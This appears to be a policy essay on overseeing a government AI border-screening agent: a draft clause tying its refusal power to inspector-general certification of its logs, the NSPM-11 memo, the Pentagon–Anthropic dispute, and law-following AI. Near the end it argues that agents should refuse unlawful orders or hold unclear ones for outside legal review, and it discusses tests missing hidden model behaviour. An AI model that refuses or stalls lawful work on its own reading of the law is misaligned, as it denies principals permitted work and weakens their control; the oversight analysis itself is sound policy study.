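> (a) By the fifth day of each month, the agency shall give its inspector general the screening agent's complete log for the previous month and every version of its instructions. (b) Within ten working days, the inspector general shall certify the log if it matches the daily roots and the watchlist owner's records and the inspector general's staff can search it without the agency's help. The certificate does not approve any decision in the log. (c) If nobody has certified the log by the end of the month, the agent may not refuse applications, and no federal money may pay for it to do so. Any refusal it then makes has no legal effect, and an officer shall decide the application. (d) In an emergency, the Secretary may personally postpone this lapse for 14 days, up to twice in any 12 months. The Secretary shall name the specific threat, explain why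 officers cannot review the refusals, and notify the inspector general and the responsible committees within 24 hours. The agent shall keep its log throughout. (e) If the agency believes it has complied, or if the inspector general's post is vacant, the agency may ask the federal district court in Washington to examine the log in private and issue the certificate.

Suppose the agency stops producing logs on 1 November. The November log is due on 5 December, and the agent loses its power to refuse at the end of that month. It will have refused about 49,000 people in those 61 days. If the Secretary uses both emergency extensions, the total is

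89 × 800 ≈ 71,000.

That is still a lot of people, but about a ninth of the number it would refuse during a dispute as long as McGahn's.

The exception has a strict limit because an agency could otherwise renew it every 14 days. Fourteen days should be long enough to find 17 officers. A real emergency may justify keeping the agent working, but it rarely justifies hiding the log from an IG who already has clearance.

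Paragraph (c) also lets a traveller who was refused argue in court that the refusal was void, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the Justice Department. Paragraph (e) protects the agency from a slow or hostile IG, and stops a vacancy in the IG's post from blocking a compliant agency.

The clause won't stop a president from appointing an IG who signs everything. GAO should therefore get the same roots and say publicly if it thinks a certificate is wrong. The agency could also have officers approve the agent's refusals without reading them, so auditors would still need to check how long each approval took.

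### What a vendor may refuse

The company that supplies the model might be able to stop an abuse sooner than Congress could, but NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, is meant to prevent such intervention. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. To the extent the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too.

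An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it within 30 days to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum doesn't require a report to Congress or an inspector general. Its policies forbid unlawful surveillance, so in principle an agency could drop a vendor for helping with it, but the agency that ordered the surveillance would be the one deciding whether to drop the vendor.

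A contract that let a vendor cut off service when an agency withheld its logs would probably conflict with NSPM-11. The draft clause avoids this problem because the law withdraws the agent's authority and the vendor does not interfere with the system.

### The Anthropic dispute

NSPM-11 followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest published account of the facts.

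In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated AI. On February 24, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

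Anthropic refused. On February 26 Amodei said the company understood that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that it "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

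The Pentagon issued two formal labels under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the dispute went to two courts.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on one label and on the wider ban. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. In a four-page justification, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She held that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

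A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label 2–1 on September 25. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

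The judges disagreed partly about which model to consider. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", so it hardly mattered that Anthropic couldn't alter the installed version. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and found nothing in the record to explain why this wasn't enough. The general worry is reasonable, because tests can miss hidden behaviour, as Lamerton and Roger found, but it applies to every vendor. The government also conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

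On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). When the same court refused to suspend the label in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The rehearing request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, but the second label stands until it does.

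### Should a company have a veto?

Voters didn't elect Anthropic's executives and can't remove them. A company may refuse for commercial reasons, or under pressure from investors or another government, and its executives don't see the intelligence behind an order. A Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. A commander can't plan an operation that depends on such a call. If companies could switch off a government's AI, a few of them would also have the sort of concentrated power that oversight is supposed to prevent.

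On the other side, a company knows where its model fails, and more people have to agree to an unlawful order if it needs the company's help. Declining to sell a product is also different from being able to turn it off. Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If a company can lose the rest of its government business for refusing a contract term, other companies will learn not to object.

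A company's right to decline a sale seems worth protecting, but not a power to switch off an agency's agents. Neither is much of a safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Judge Lin described the limits on the Pentagon's use as purely contractual, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to them because it couldn't see what staff typed.

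Vendors could be more useful as a source of evidence. The government version of Claude gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic can't read the scores, and they don't affect the model's answers. An IG with access to them could review the most suspicious prompts first. Contracts could also let a vendor report suspected misuse to the IG without giving the vendor any control over the system.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

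An agent could also be a check on its own users. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but otherwise be loyal to the people they work for. The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, which assumes that someone acting for another person still has to obey the law (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

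The proposal's supporters call the alternative an "AI henchman". It lacks the fear of prosecution that the law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted by Lawfare, calls "a very powerful check" on officials.

But somebody has to decide what the law means. If the vendor does it during training, a private company's lawyers interpret the Constitution for the government. If the agency's lawyers do it, they can write an opinion that the order is lawful. Judges usually rule only afterwards. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent, and that an action that is harmless when people do it may do great damage at an AI system's speed and scale.

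The line about the engineer's home town shows how hard this can be. An order to refuse everyone who works for a certain newspaper is plainly suspect, but an order to refuse applicants from one town might come from prejudice or from a report about a forger there, and the agent can't tell which. It would do better to hold an unclear order and send it to a government lawyer outside the border agency, with a copy to the IG. This needn't cause delays if the agent checks each instruction when it arrives. If it held one in ten of the year's changes, the lawyer would get about ten questions.

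Military commanders have a stronger objection. An agent that stops to query an order during an attack could get people killed, and an enemy might learn to trigger refusals, for instance by making a missile battery look like a hospital. Wrongful refusals could also be more widespread than among soldiers, because every copy of an agent might refuse at once. But soldiers already have a duty to disobey patently illegal orders, and military law presumes that other orders are lawful. Agents could follow the same rule. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective".

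It is less clear whether NSPM-11 allows a vendor to build in refusals, since an agency could say that the vendor was preventing the use of its own product. The government's safest course is to specify the refusals itself and test them before it accepts the model. An agency with its own copy of the model could later train the refusals away, but the measured weights would no longer match the version the IG had tested.

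If an agent refused to turn away people from that town, a determined official could still have officers do it by hand, but would first have to persuade those officers.
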